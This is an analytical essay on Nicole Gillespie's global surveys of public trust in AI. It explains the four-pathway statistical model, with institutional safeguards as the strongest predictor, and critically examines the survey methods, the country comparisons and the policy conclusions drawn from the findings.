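# Nicole Gillespie's account of the four pathways to trust in AI

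## The survey and the model

Survey researchers use "trust in artificial intelligence (AI)" to mean a person's readiness to depend on an AI system, for instance by acting on its output or giving it personal data. In February 2023 Nicole Gillespie, a scholar of trust in organisations, and four co-authors published *Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Global Study*. It draws on a survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries, conducted in September and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

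Gillespie's team measured how many people trust AI and built a statistical model of why some trust it more than others. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Queensland's web page for the study, summarises the model's four "pathways" to trust. The institutional pathway covers safeguards, laws and confidence in the organisations behind AI. The motivational pathway covers the benefits people expect, the uncertainty reduction pathway covers their concern about risks, and the knowledge pathway covers their understanding of AI and their ease with digital technology. The team found that the institutional pathway was the strongest. If the team is right, credible rules and institutions matter more for public trust than teaching people how AI works.

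### Gillespie, her co-authors and the money

Gillespie trained as an organisational psychologist, and much of her research concerns trust under strain. The publications on her Melbourne Business School staff profile include a 2009 article on repairing trust after an organisation fails, a 2016 article on how controls affect employees' trust in their employer, and a 2021 case study of an automatic debt-recovery system. As that record might suggest, the 2023 survey has many questions about the institutions around a machine, as well as about the machine's performance.

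Gillespie joined the University of Queensland's business school in January 2010 and became its KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust, a post listed in the university's *Professor Nicole Gillespie*. KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm. She has since moved to the University of Melbourne as Chair of Trust, a joint appointment of the university and its business school. KPMG Australia is the industry partner there too, according to the university's *Meet our new Chair of Trust, Nicole Gillespie*.

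Her co-authors on the 2023 study were Steve Lockey, Caitlin Curtis and Javad Pool, all researchers at the University of Queensland, and Ali Akbari, whom the university lists among the KPMG advisers. The work was funded by an Australian Government research grant to the university's AI Collaboratory and by the grant attached to the KPMG chair. The university team led the design, fieldwork, analysis and reporting, but KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject. It advises organisations on their use of AI and has produced guides with Gillespie to "trustworthy" AI and organisational trust, so it benefits from a finding that good governance wins trust. That is a reason to look closely at the team's methods of measurement, though hardly a reason to dismiss the result. KPMG and the University of Melbourne funded the successor survey of 47 countries, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*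 (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025).

### How the survey worked

The team recruited about 1,000 people in each country from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys, and matched each sample to the national population on age, gender and region. Six of the countries are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Finland and Estonia) and six in Asia (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel). The others are the United States, Canada, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. The researchers chose all 17 as leaders in AI activity and readiness within their regions, so the sample does not represent the world as a whole. Four of them (Brazil, India, China and South Africa) are emerging economies, which the researchers group as the BICS countries.

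Asking people about "AI" is vague, because a person may welcome software that spots tumours but detest software that sorts job applications. The team therefore randomly assigned each respondent to one of five versions of the questions, covering AI in general or its use in healthcare, public safety and security, human resources, or recommender systems that suggest products or films. An even split gives roughly 3,400 people per version, or about 200 in each country. Because the assignment was random, a gap between the versions reflects the use of AI in question rather than differences between the groups. Respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than AI in human resources.

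Across all versions, 39% of people were willing to trust AI. The other 61% were ambivalent or unwilling, so that figure is not a count of opponents.

### What the team meant by trust

Gillespie's team defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, by relying on its output or sharing data with it, because one expects it to work well. The team adapted this definition from one that psychologists have long used for trust between people. Vulnerability is central to it because a person who relies on a system stands to lose something if the system fails.

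The team measured three attitudes, each with its own set of questions:

- **Trust**, with eight questions. Some concern reliance (how willing are you to rely on what the system tells you?) and others concern data (how willing are you to share the information about yourself that it needs?).
- **Perceived trustworthiness**, with 14 questions about the system's qualities. Does it do its job accurately? Is it helpful to people, safe to use, and fair?
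- **Acceptance**, with three questions: how far do you accept the use of the system, how far do you approve of it, and how far do you embrace it?

According to the University of Queensland's summary, respondents had faith in the capability and helpfulness of AI systems but were more sceptical about safety, security and fairness.

A person can give an AI system a high score for trustworthiness without giving it a high score for trust. For example, a patient whose clinic uses AI to examine photographs of moles may believe that the system is as accurate as a dermatologist, secure, and fair to patients of every skin colour. But a missed melanoma could kill her, so she is unwilling to make herself vulnerable to the system. She refuses to rely on its assessment alone and would rather not have her photographs stored. Acceptance can differ from both trustworthiness and trust. She might be glad that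 the clinic uses the system as a first check for other people.

Research on trust in AI partly supports the distinction. In their review, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate perceived trustworthiness, the attitude of trust, and trusting behaviour. They note that even people's views of an AI system's ability do not correlate perfectly with how much they say they trust it. Trust also depends partly on a person's general inclination to trust. Attitude and behaviour can differ widely, in either direction. Some people report trusting a system they never use. In one cross-cultural experiment in the review, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

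Scholars also disagree about whether "trust" is the right word. Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on a machine, as they do on a chair, because real trust requires a party with motives such as good will. Everett and colleagues answer that people treat AI as something they can trust, whether or not the philosophers are correct. Participants in one experiment found "I trust the AI" natural to say and "I trust the moon" odd. This answer seems good enough for a survey of attitudes, in which Gillespie's team asked people what they believed and what they would be willing to do, but did not observe anyone using AI.

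In the model, the team merged perceived trustworthiness and willingness to trust into a single measure, called trust. Many questionnaires also mix the two, and Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can or even should fully separate them. But if confidence in institutions goes with higher trust, the merged measure cannot show whether confident people think better of the AI system itself or are just more willing to take a chance on it, which is the difference that matters for the patient with the moles.

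### How to read the model

The team used a structural equation model. Researchers can't observe an attitude such as "confidence in institutions" directly, so they infer it from survey answers. Each answer is an imperfect sign of the attitude, because people misread questions or tick boxes in a hurry. But answers to related questions tend to rise and fall together, and the model treats what they share as the underlying attitude and the rest as noise. At the same time, it estimates the links between attitudes. The researchers decide beforehand which attitudes may lead to which others and draw these links as arrows. The computer then finds the arrow strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

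Each arrow has a standardised coefficient, B, expressed in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about five people in six. B is the difference in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in the driver, when the other drivers are equal. This common unit lets readers compare drivers that the team measured with different questions.

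These are the 2023 estimates:

| Link | B |
|---|---|
| Institutional pathway (safeguards and confidence in organisations) to trust | .50 |
| Motivational pathway (expected benefits) to trust | .37 |
| Uncertainty reduction pathway (concern about risks) to trust | −.14 |
| Knowledge pathway (understanding of AI and digital skill) to trust | .12 |
| Country group and demographic characteristics | .01 to .02 |
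| Trust to acceptance | .87 |

Suppose two people expect the same benefits from AI, worry equally about its risks, know the same amount about it and belong to the same demographic group. One of them is a standard deviation higher on the institutional driver, meaning she has more faith in the current safeguards and in the organisations that run AI. The model predicts that her trust will be half a standard deviation higher. If the other person's trust is average, her predicted trust is higher than that of about 69% of people, again assuming a bell-shaped spread. The model also predicts that her acceptance of AI will be about .43 of a standard deviation higher, which is the half standard deviation of trust multiplied by .87.

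One standard deviation more knowledge predicts only .12 more trust, so a person would need to be about four standard deviations above another in knowledge to match the institutional difference. Very few pairs of people are that far apart. The institutional and motivational coefficients are much closer to each other, so expected benefits are not a minor predictor of trust.

The negative sign on the uncertainty pathway means that people who worry more about AI trust it less. The coefficient is small, which is perhaps the surprise in the table, given how much public discussion of AI is about its dangers.

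Together the drivers explain 84% of the variance in trust. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the unexplained 16% means that the model's prediction of a person's trust would typically miss by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is very close for an attitude. If the four drivers were unrelated, each would explain a share of the variance equal to the square of its coefficient, and those squares add up to only 42%. The other half of the 84% must come from overlap between the drivers. For example, people who have confidence in institutions also tend to expect benefits. A comparison made "when the other drivers are equal" is therefore a statistical one, between kinds of people who are less common in real life than the phrase suggests.

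The model explains 74% of the variance in acceptance. Nearly all of that comes through trust, which has a coefficient of .87 and by itself accounts for about three quarters of the variance.

The coefficients for country group and demographics measure the differences in trust that remain once people are equal on the four drivers, and they are tiny. Without that adjustment, however, the groups do differ. The University of Queensland describes "stark differences" between countries, with people in Western countries warier of AI than people in the BICS countries, and it reports more trust among the young, the university-educated and managers. According to the model, a Brazilian and a Canadian with the same confidence in institutions, the same hopes and worries and the same knowledge would trust AI about equally. In this account, the two countries differ in trust because their people typically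 hold different views of institutions, benefits and risks.

None of this shows that the model's arrows represent causes. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) use the phrase "trust-supporting mechanisms" in the subtitle of *Trust in AI*, a book chapter about the same 17,193 respondents. That is a stronger claim than coefficients from a single survey can support.

### The 2020 forerunner

In 2020 the team surveyed people in Australia, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and in 2021 they published their first model of what drives trust in AI. In that model too, belief that current safeguards are adequate was the strongest predictor of trust.

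The two models differ too much for their numbers to be compared directly. The team used path analysis for the earlier one. This method also estimates directional links between variables, but it treats a respondent's score on a group of questions as an exact measure of the attitude, ignoring measurement error. That error usually makes links look weaker than they are, and it can shift some of a poorly measured driver's estimated effect to a well measured one.

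The drivers also differed. The 2020 model had "AI uncertainty", a sense that the effects of AI are hard to foresee, where the 2023 model has concern about risks. The name "uncertainty reduction pathway" arguably suits the older measure better, because a person can be concerned about losing her job to AI while being quite certain that it will happen.

A more serious difference is that the 2020 model did not measure expected benefits. People who think AI is well regulated may well also expect more benefit from it, so the coefficient for safeguards could have been inflated by some of the effect of expected benefits. The 2023 model is a harder test because it includes both, and the institutional driver was still the strongest.

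Between 2020 and 2022, trust in AI rose in all five countries surveyed in both years, as did people's awareness of AI. The University of Queensland reports no change, however, in how adequate people thought the safeguards were, or in their confidence in the organisations that develop, use and govern AI. The institutional pathway therefore apparently did not drive the rise in trust, even though it has the largest coefficient in the model. Both findings can be true because the coefficient compares different people at one time. A driver can distinguish people who trust AI from those who are wary of it in a given year and still have little to do with why trust rises across a whole country by the next survey.

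## The institutional pathway: safeguards and confidence in institutions

The institutional driver has the largest coefficient in the model, at .50. It combines two beliefs: that current laws, rules and governance are enough to make AI safe, and that people can rely on the government and on technology and commercial companies to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest.

The theory is that people who cannot judge a new technology for themselves look to authoritative institutions for assurance. An airline passenger cannot inspect the engines, but she boards because she assumes that an aviation authority certifies the aircraft and that the airline maintains it. Most people cannot inspect an AI system either, and Gillespie's team expects them to rely on institutions in much the same way.

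### Two beliefs, one coefficient

In 2025, Gillespie and colleagues measured belief in safeguards by asking how far people agreed that regulation of AI is adequate, that current law helps to make its use safe, that governance processes protect sufficiently against problems, and that there are enough safeguards for them to feel comfortable with its use. They measured confidence by asking how far several kinds of organisation could be counted on to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. The 2022 measure of confidence covered government and companies. In 2025 the team added research and healthcare institutions, which people rate much more highly.

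Answers to the statement about feeling comfortable may reflect people's attitudes to AI as well as their opinions of the law. Someone who dislikes dealing with machines, for example, is unlikely to agree that the safeguards make her comfortable, whatever she thinks of the law. This overlap would make the link between safeguards and trust look stronger than it is.

Because the model joins the two beliefs into one driver, its single coefficient cannot show which of them matters more. A government would like to know, since it can pass a law more quickly than it can repair its reputation. There is a clue in the simple correlations that Gillespie and colleagues report for 2025. Belief in safeguards correlates with trust at .67, confidence in organisations correlates with trust at .54, and the two beliefs correlate with each other at .51. If these were the only two predictors of trust, the standardised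 coefficient for safeguards would be

(.67 − .54 × .51) / (1 − .51²) ≈ .53

and the same formula, with .67 and .54 swapped, gives about .27 for confidence. On this rough reckoning, belief in safeguards counts for about twice as much. But the calculation leaves out expected benefits and the other drivers, and the statement about comfort may flatter the safeguards measure.

### What people think of the rules and the organisations

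In the 2023 study, 39% of people thought the safeguards around AI were sufficient. This share was 74% to 80% in India and China, and 13% to 17% in Japan and South Korea. 71% of people wanted regulation, and about a third had low confidence in government and in companies to handle AI.

The totals were similar in the 2025 survey of 47 countries, where 43% thought the safeguards sufficient, 38% disagreed and 19% were neutral, while 70% said that AI needs regulation. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes the regulatory landscape as falling short of public expectations. That is fair for the advanced economies, where 37% thought the safeguards sufficient, but less so for the emerging ones, where 55% did. The share was highest in India (73%) and lowest in Japan, Finland and New Zealand (23%). India was also the only country where fewer than half (48%)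 wanted regulation.

Confidence depends heavily on the organisation. Gillespie and colleagues found that 40% of people had low confidence in their own government to develop and use AI in the public interest. People had the most confidence in universities and research institutions. In emerging economies, 84% of people had at least moderate confidence in large technology companies, compared with 64% in advanced economies and only 46% in New Zealand.

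It is unclear how much these opinions have to do with actual laws, because 83% of people knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Since 43% thought the safeguards sufficient and only 17% knew of any rules, at least 26% approved of the safeguards without knowing of any rules. (This figure is approximate because the 43% is an average over the four statements.) Many respondents were presumably expressing a general faith that somebody is in charge, or a general doubt about it. That fits the theory of deference quite well, since people can trust a regulator without knowing its regulations.

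The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found low trust in traditional institutions and high confidence in AI chatbots. In three rounds of the project's international survey between March and August 2025, people consistently said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Someone who despairs of politicians might turn to AI for that reason. These findings need not contradict the institutional pathway, because they describe average levels of trust. Even if average trust in institutions were low everywhere, the people who trusted institutions most could still be the most trusting of AI. The question about representatives also concerned politicians in general, rather than their handling of AI.

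### Brazil, South Korea and Estonia

Brazil and South Korea illustrate the pathway. In the 2023 study, the two countries had nearly the same average scores for the perceived benefits of AI (3.8 and 3.7 out of 5) and its perceived risks (3.4 and 3.5). But Brazilians rated their safeguards at 4.5 out of 7, while South Koreans rated theirs at 3.4. Average trust was 4.7 in Brazil and 4.0 in South Korea. Knowledge of AI does not explain the gap in trust, because South Koreans reported more knowledge than Brazilians, and greater knowledge is associated with higher trust in the model.

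Estonia is an exception to the pattern. Estonians rated their safeguards at 4.0, well above the South Korean figure, yet their trust in AI was lower, at 3.7. They were no more worried about its risks than South Koreans. They reported knowing much less about AI, but knowledge has a small coefficient in the model.

In the 2025 figures, Lithuanians were less willing to trust AI than the British were (3.7 against 3.9), even though they rated their safeguards higher (4.3 against 3.6). They also expected more benefits, worried slightly less about risks and felt they knew slightly more.

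These comparisons between countries cannot confirm or refute the model, which is about differences between individuals. Countries with more faith in the safeguards could also have more trust in AI even if, within every country, people with that faith trusted AI no more than people without it. This could happen if, for example, fast economic growth had made whole populations more hopeful about both their government and AI.

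Averaging also removes most of the variation among individuals, which tends to make correlations look stronger. The correlation between average trust and the average rating of safeguards is about .91 when calculated from the country figures that Gillespie and colleagues publish for 2025, compared with .67 among individuals. In addition, 17 countries form 136 possible pairs, so it is easy to find a pair that illustrates almost any claim.

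### Belief in safeguards and the safeguards themselves

In the model, people who think they are protected trust AI more, whether or not they are right. The model does not measure the laws themselves. The four BICS countries were the most trusting in the 2023 study, although they rank low on international indices of governance.

Those indices are not specific to AI, but Gillespie and colleagues also describe each country's AI rules at the time of the 2025 survey, and the ratings match these only partly. China and Singapore stood out for the breadth of their measures, and people there rated the safeguards highly, at 5.2 and 4.5 out of 7 respectively. But India, which was still debating a proposed law, had the highest rating, at 5.3. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had guidelines but no comprehensive legislation, both scored 5.1.

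People who reported a high household income were also much more likely to think existing regulation was sufficient (69%) than those on low incomes (28%). Rich and poor people in a country live under the same laws, although the laws may not protect them equally. Some of the gap in views may come from differences between countries, since the figures pool all 47.

The European Union adopted a comprehensive law, the AI Act, in 2024, but the 2025 study found that people in countries under the Act were no more satisfied with safeguards than people in other advanced economies. If good law produced belief in safeguards, people in the EU should have been more satisfied. The mean published rating is about 3.8 out of 7 both for the 19 advanced economies in the EU and for the other 11. Within the EU, under the same Act, ratings ranged from 3.3 in Finland and Sweden to 4.5 in Latvia.

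The team attributes this result to timing, since they finished collecting data in mid-January 2025 and the Act's first obligations took effect that February. This explanation is reasonable. An amendment has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The survey therefore suggests that adopting a law was not enough to reassure the public, but it could not show whether people feel reassured after living under an enforced law for some years.

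Public awareness of AI rules may matter more for confidence than whether the rules exist. Among the advanced economies, Norway had the highest awareness of AI law or policy (32%), followed by Estonia, Latvia, Singapore and Switzerland (24% each). These five and Lithuania were the only advanced economies where people rated their safeguards at 4.3 or more. Estonia and Latvia are under the same Act as Finland and Sweden, where awareness was lower and opinion of the safeguards was much worse. This is the survey's best evidence in favour of telling people about the law, but it is only a comparison of countries. People with training in AI were also both more aware of the rules and more trusting, so training could account for part of the pattern.

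### From the model to the law

The 2023 study drew a policy conclusion from the model. In a passage that iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* quotes, the team called an appropriate legal framework "a critical first step" towards strengthening trust, given that most people were unconvinced by the existing one. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. People who believe in the safeguards trust AI more.
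2. Most people do not believe in them.
3. Better laws, properly explained, would lead more people to believe in them.
4. People who came to believe in them would then trust AI more.

The conclusion is that governments should govern AI better and tell the public about it.

The surveys support a correlation between trust in AI and the belief that safeguards are adequate, and they indicate that many people lack this belief. They offer much less support for the idea that better laws would change the belief, as the European result shows. They also cannot show that changing the belief would change trust. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their data, but iTnews reported that low trust in Australia was "driven largely by" a perceived lack of safeguards.

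South Korea comes close to a natural test of the last premise, because South Koreans' average rating of safeguards rose from 3.4 in 2022 to 4.0 in 2024. Their willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1, but willingness fell in most of the other countries surveyed in both years, so the steady rating may be a relative gain rather than evidence against the argument.

Telling people about safeguards is a promising part of the argument because safeguards often already exist. James Mabbott, the partner in charge of KPMG Futures, told iTnews in 2023 that Australia had no specific law on AI, but that laws on privacy, data security, competition and discrimination could apply to it. He also said that Australians expected an independent AI regulator. In the 2025 survey, 64% of people across all countries supported a dedicated regulator, the least popular of the five arrangements the team asked about. International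 law was the most popular, with 76%.

But if all four premises are true, a government could increase trust in AI without inspections or fines, by paying for an advertising campaign about how safe AI is. If the campaign worked, people would believe more strongly in the safeguards and trust AI more, just as if the protection were real. They would then share medical records with systems that nobody had checked. The model includes people's beliefs about safeguards but not the safeguards themselves, so it cannot distinguish this outcome from the intended one.

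Gillespie and colleagues reply that the lower trust in advanced economies may be rational caution, given the present state of governance and people's limited knowledge of AI, and they advise against treating it as a deficit. In their view, trust is well placed when it rests on an accurate assessment of a system's benefits, limits and safeguards. They also warn that high trust can lead to complacency, and they want policymakers to enforce rules as well as publicise them.

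The reply is right that trust is good only when people have judged correctly. A rise in trust is therefore not a success in itself, and a country with a low score in the surveys may be doing better than a country with a high one. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's beliefs with the quality of the systems and laws they live with. Gillespie's team did not measure that quality. The case for regulating AI does not depend on increasing trust, because a law that prevents harm is worth having anyway.

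Organisations can also offer assurance of their own. About three in four people in the 2022 survey said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if its owner used measures such as monitoring, ethics reviews or certification. In 2025 the team asked about eight measures, and on average 83% of people said each would make them more willing. The most popular was the right to opt out of having their data used (86%), followed by monitoring of accuracy, staff training, human power to override the system, and laws or policies on responsible use (84% each). Assurance by an independent third party came last (74%). Unfortunately, an outside check is probably the best protection against undeserved trust, since an organisation can easily announce that it monitors its own system.

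The question was hypothetical and easy to agree with, since every measure on the list sounds good and agreeing required nothing of respondents. Seven of the eight measures scored between 82% and 86%, which suggests that many people were approving of precautions in general rather than weighing one against another. "More willing" is also a low bar, because a person who moves from complete refusal to strong reluctance has become more willing. The answers show fairly well that people want assurance and care somewhat less about third parties, but not how much a certificate would change people's behavior.

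Researchers could test whether certification affects trust by telling a random half of a group that an independent body had certified an AI system, then measuring whether those people shared more data with it or followed more of its advice than the rest did. If they also showed some people a certificate from a body that had plainly checked nothing, they would learn whether the public can tell meaningful certification from empty certification.

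## Perceived benefits, perceived risks and knowledge of AI

The other three pathways are based on what people think of AI itself or how well they think they understand it. Expected benefits have by far the largest coefficient of the three (.37, compared with −.14 for concern about risks and .12 for knowledge).

### Expected benefits

The theory behind the motivational pathway is that relying on a machine is risky, and people are more willing to take the risk when they expect to benefit. Someone who hopes a translation app will help her on a holiday in Japan has a reason to rely on it and tolerate a few mistakes, while someone who never travels has no such reason, however good the app is.

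Gillespie's team asked people how far they expected AI to produce each of a list of possible benefits. The list included benefits to processes, such as greater efficiency and lower costs, and benefits to people, such as better outcomes or fairer treatment. A system can easily improve a process without benefiting the people it serves. For example, a bank that replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot cuts its costs even if its customers don't get better answers.

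In the 2025 survey, 88% of people expected AI to improve efficiency at least to a moderate extent, and 74% expected it to increase fairness. Gillespie and colleagues also asked whether people had experienced or observed each benefit, and 82% had for efficiency but only 54% had for fairness. The two questions used different answer scales, so the comparison is rough, but far more people seem to expect AI to increase fairness than have seen it do so. The pathway covers only expectations, so a person can score high on it without ever having benefited from AI.

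In 2025, 83% of people expected benefits from AI, but only 42% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Another 32% thought the opposite, and 26% thought they were balanced. Since 88% expected greater efficiency and 85% were concerned about cybersecurity, at least 73% must have held both views.

The model has separate drivers for benefits and risks, and does not include the overall judgement of how they balance. This is sensible, because a person with great hopes and great fears might call the two balanced, as might a person who has hardly thought about AI, and a single question about the balance would not distinguish them.

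Expectations of benefit differ between countries more than fears do. In emerging economies 90% of people expected benefits, compared with 79% in advanced ones. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may offer more where resources such as doctors are scarce. A villager a day's journey from a clinic may compare an AI diagnosis with no diagnosis, while a patient in Helsinki compares it with her doctor's.

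### Healthcare and hiring

Randomly assigning people to answer about different uses of AI partially tests the motivational pathway. In the 2023 study, 44% of those asked about AI in healthcare were willing to trust it, compared with 34% of those asked about AI in human resources. With about 3,400 people per version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than two or three percentage points. The gap was the same size in the 2025 survey (52% against 42%), and healthcare was the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries.

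Gillespie's team attributed the difference to direct benefit, because a more accurate diagnosis helps the patient. But they also mentioned that people's trust in doctors could explain it. If that is the main reason, the result supports the institutional pathway at least as much as the motivational one, since people would be trusting the AI system because of who uses it.

Two further differences between the versions make the result harder to interpret. First, patients and doctors usually want the same thing, whereas a job applicant wants the job and the employer wants the best candidate, who may be someone else. An applicant could think the software is accurate and fear it for that reason. Second, the descriptions differed in tone. In the 2025 survey, people read that healthcare AI is used to "improve the diagnosis of disease", which already implies a benefit. The description of human resources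 AI included predicting which employees are most likely to quit, and few employees would want their manager to have that prediction.

The assignment therefore shows that the use of AI affects trust, but not which feature of the use is responsible. The effect is consistent with the review by Everett and colleagues, who argue that trust in AI varies with the context and the particular system, and that it concerns morality as well as performance. To separate the explanations, researchers could describe the same diagnostic system to everybody and vary only its owner. If people trusted the system much less when an insurance company owned it than when a hospital did, the benefit of an accurate diagnosis could not fully explain their trust in it.

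The team recommends designing and using AI so that it benefits people. They also warn against "benefit selling", in which an organisation wins support by promoting the advantages of AI. The warning is needed because, if perceiving benefits causes people to trust AI, exaggerated promises would raise trust at least until customers tried the product, just as advertising safeguards would.

### Concern about risks

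Nobody can be sure how an AI system will behave. The uncertainty reduction pathway is based on the idea that people accept this uncertainty more readily if they are less worried about what could go wrong. Gillespie's team measured this worry by asking people how concerned they were about each of several risks, including cybersecurity attacks, loss of privacy, manipulation, job loss, system failure and bias.

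A worker who is sure she will lose her job to AI can be concerned without being uncertain. The answers also mix likelihood with severity. One person may be very concerned about system failure because he expects it every week, and another because a single failure in a hospital could kill somebody.

A list of risks can also miss general unease about AI. Japan was among the five countries least concerned about cybersecurity in the 2025 survey. Yet when Gillespie and colleagues asked how people felt about AI, 70% of people in Japan said they were worried, compared with 61% overall.

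In the 2023 study, 73% of people were concerned about the risks of AI. Average concern differed little between countries, ranging from 3.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. If individuals' scores have a standard deviation of about one point, the most and least concerned countries would be half a standard deviation apart, and the model would predict a difference in trust of only .07 of a standard deviation (.5 × .14). This is far too little to account for the large differences in trust between countries.

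The 2025 figures show the same pattern. Almost the same share of people were concerned in advanced economies (79%) as in emerging ones (78%), but 39% were willing to trust AI in advanced economies, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Greece had the highest level of concern, at 87%, but ranked 20th of the 47 countries for trust. There is some sign of a link where concern was lowest. The four countries less concerned than Japan about cybersecurity were China, Egypt, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and all four were among the six most trusting, but Japan ranked second from last for trust.

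Gillespie's team inferred from the coefficients that the benefits of AI outweigh people's worries when they decide whether to trust it. This is a reasonable explanation of why some people trust AI more than others, but worry could still have a large effect on the general level of trust. If everyone in a town were equally afraid of a polluted river, fear would keep most of them out of the water, but its coefficient would be zero because the few who swam would be just as afraid as everyone else. Concern about AI is less uniform than that, but it is widespread, and the model can measure its effect only where people differ.

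The model may also attribute some of the distrust that began with concern to a poor view of safeguards. For example, a man who worries about his medical data may conclude that privacy laws are too weak, and so score low on safeguards as well as high on concern.

A weak coefficient also does not measure how serious the risks are. In 2025, 43% of people said they had experienced or observed negative outcomes from AI, and more than half had come across inaccurate results. Bias caused the least concern of the 13 risks listed, possibly because it is hard to see. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people may not know that AI systems can reproduce the biases in their data. A rejected job applicant, for example, does not see the other applications, so she cannot tell whether the software treated her unfairly.

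The team recommends that organisations address people's concerns by reducing the risks. The small coefficient suggests that this would increase trust only a little, but, as with regulation, gaining trust is not the main reason to do it.

### Feeling informed and being informed

The theory behind the knowledge pathway is that knowledge increases trust, because people who understand a system can better predict what it will do, and people who are good with technology expect to cope when something goes wrong. But knowledge could also reduce trust. For example, someone who learns that chatbots sometimes invent references will check the next reference a chatbot gives them.

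The knowledge driver in the 2023 model was based on people's own ratings of their understanding and digital skill. The team tested people separately by asking them which common technologies use AI. In the 2023 study, 60% of men and 42% of women said they understood AI, but women were just as good as men at identifying where it is used. Much of the 18-point gap may therefore be a difference in confidence.

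The test was narrow, though. In its 2025 version, people had to say whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition rely on AI. A person can answer all three correctly without knowing how any of these technologies works, so men and women could still differ in knowledge that the test did not cover.

People can also feel competent with little instruction. In 2025, 60% said they could use AI effectively, although only 39% had any training in it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that many AI tools are easy to use because people can type or speak to them. Using them well is harder, and two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

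In the 2023 study, felt knowledge of AI correlated at .37 with perceived benefits but only .04 with perceived risks. People who felt they understood AI saw more good in it but were about as concerned as everyone else. If knowledge worked by calming unfounded fears, its correlation with perceived risks should have been clearly negative. Learning about AI may remove some fears and add others, leaving the total about the same.

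The coefficient of .12 compares people who expect the same benefits, so the first correlation suggests that it could understate the role of knowledge. If understanding AI leads people to see its benefits, and this leads them to trust it, some of the effect of knowledge passes through the motivational pathway. If the correlation of .37 were causal, this indirect effect would be about .14 (.37 × .37), slightly more than the direct effect. But the influence may well run the other way. Enthusiasts read about AI because they already like it, and in the 2025 survey the people who felt most knowledgeable and capable were also the most interested in learning more.

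### Finland

Finns have had unusual opportunities to learn about AI. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched *Elements of AI*, a free online course for the general public that became well known abroad. In the 2023 study, Finland had relatively high awareness of AI but the lowest trust in it of the 17 countries. Gillespie's team concluded that being informed about AI does not automatically lead people to trust it.

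The conclusion is probably right, but Finland is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Being aware of AI only means having heard of it. A famous course may also reach only a small part of the population. In the 2025 survey, Finland ranked 31st of 47 countries for the share of people with any AI training, and about two in five Finns had little or no interest in learning more.

Finland's low trust also roughly fits the model as a whole. In 2025 Finns were the least likely of all to expect AI to save time on repetitive tasks, and were among those with the least faith in the safeguards. They were also the keenest on regulation, which 86% wanted. Half agreed that AI systems provide a helpful service, but only a third agreed that they are safe and secure. A course could teach Finns how machine learning works without changing these views, and it might give some of them better reasons for their doubts.

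### Confidence with AI in twelve countries

A separate survey tests the knowledge pathway better because it allows comparisons between individuals within each country. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 11,259 people gave in autumn 2024. All of them used AI or other smart technologies, which ranged from chatbots to smartwatches and robot vacuum cleaners.

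The researchers measured "self-efficacy" with AI, a person's belief that they can understand and learn to use new AI technologies. This is close to the felt knowledge in Gillespie's model, and both concern confidence rather than tested skill. The researchers measured trust with a single question about AI in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then estimated how strongly self-efficacy predicted trust among people with equally positive attitudes to AI, also adjusting for age, gender, economic status, use of AI at work and feelings about technology.

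| Country | Average trust in AI (1 to 7) | Self-efficacy to trust (standardised coefficient) | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 4.55 | .20 | 1,267 |
| France | 3.19 | .17 | 523 |
| Germany | 3.14 | .15 | 504 |
| Australia | 3.45 | .12 | 1,167 |
| Poland | 3.22 | .12 | 506 |
| South Africa | 4.45 | .11 | 1,231 |
| Ireland | 3.01 | .10 | 340 |
| Italy | 3.28 | .08 | 730 |
| Portugal | 3.79 | .07 | 1,312 |
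| United States | 3.42 | .07 | 1,269 |
| Finland | 3.37 | .05 | 608 |
| Japan | 3.81 | .05 | 1,053 |

The link between self-efficacy and trust was statistically significant in nine of the twelve countries, all but Finland, Ireland and Japan. Cvetkovic and colleagues describe self-efficacy as a predictor of trust only in specific countries, but the coefficients are positive in all twelve. Ireland's is larger than that of the United States, and it was not significant because the Irish sample was so small. Brazil and Japan probably do differ, since both samples were large and their coefficients are far apart.

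The simple average of the twelve coefficients is about .11, close to the .12 in Gillespie's model. The two analyses adjusted for different things, so the match is partly luck, but both suggest that confidence with AI has a weak positive link to trust. Positive attitudes to AI were more strongly linked to trust in all twelve countries, with coefficients from .21 to .41. Some of the statements that measured these attitudes were about the benefits of AI, so this result also fits the motivational pathway.

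General competence with technology predicted trust in AI only in South Africa, and only weakly. This casts some doubt on the digital half of Gillespie's knowledge driver, although Cvetkovic and colleagues asked different questions, such as whether new technologies had made people feel insecure about their abilities. Self-efficacy with AI predicted trust in AI developers only in Brazil, Portugal and South Africa, and it did not predict trust in social media companies in any country.

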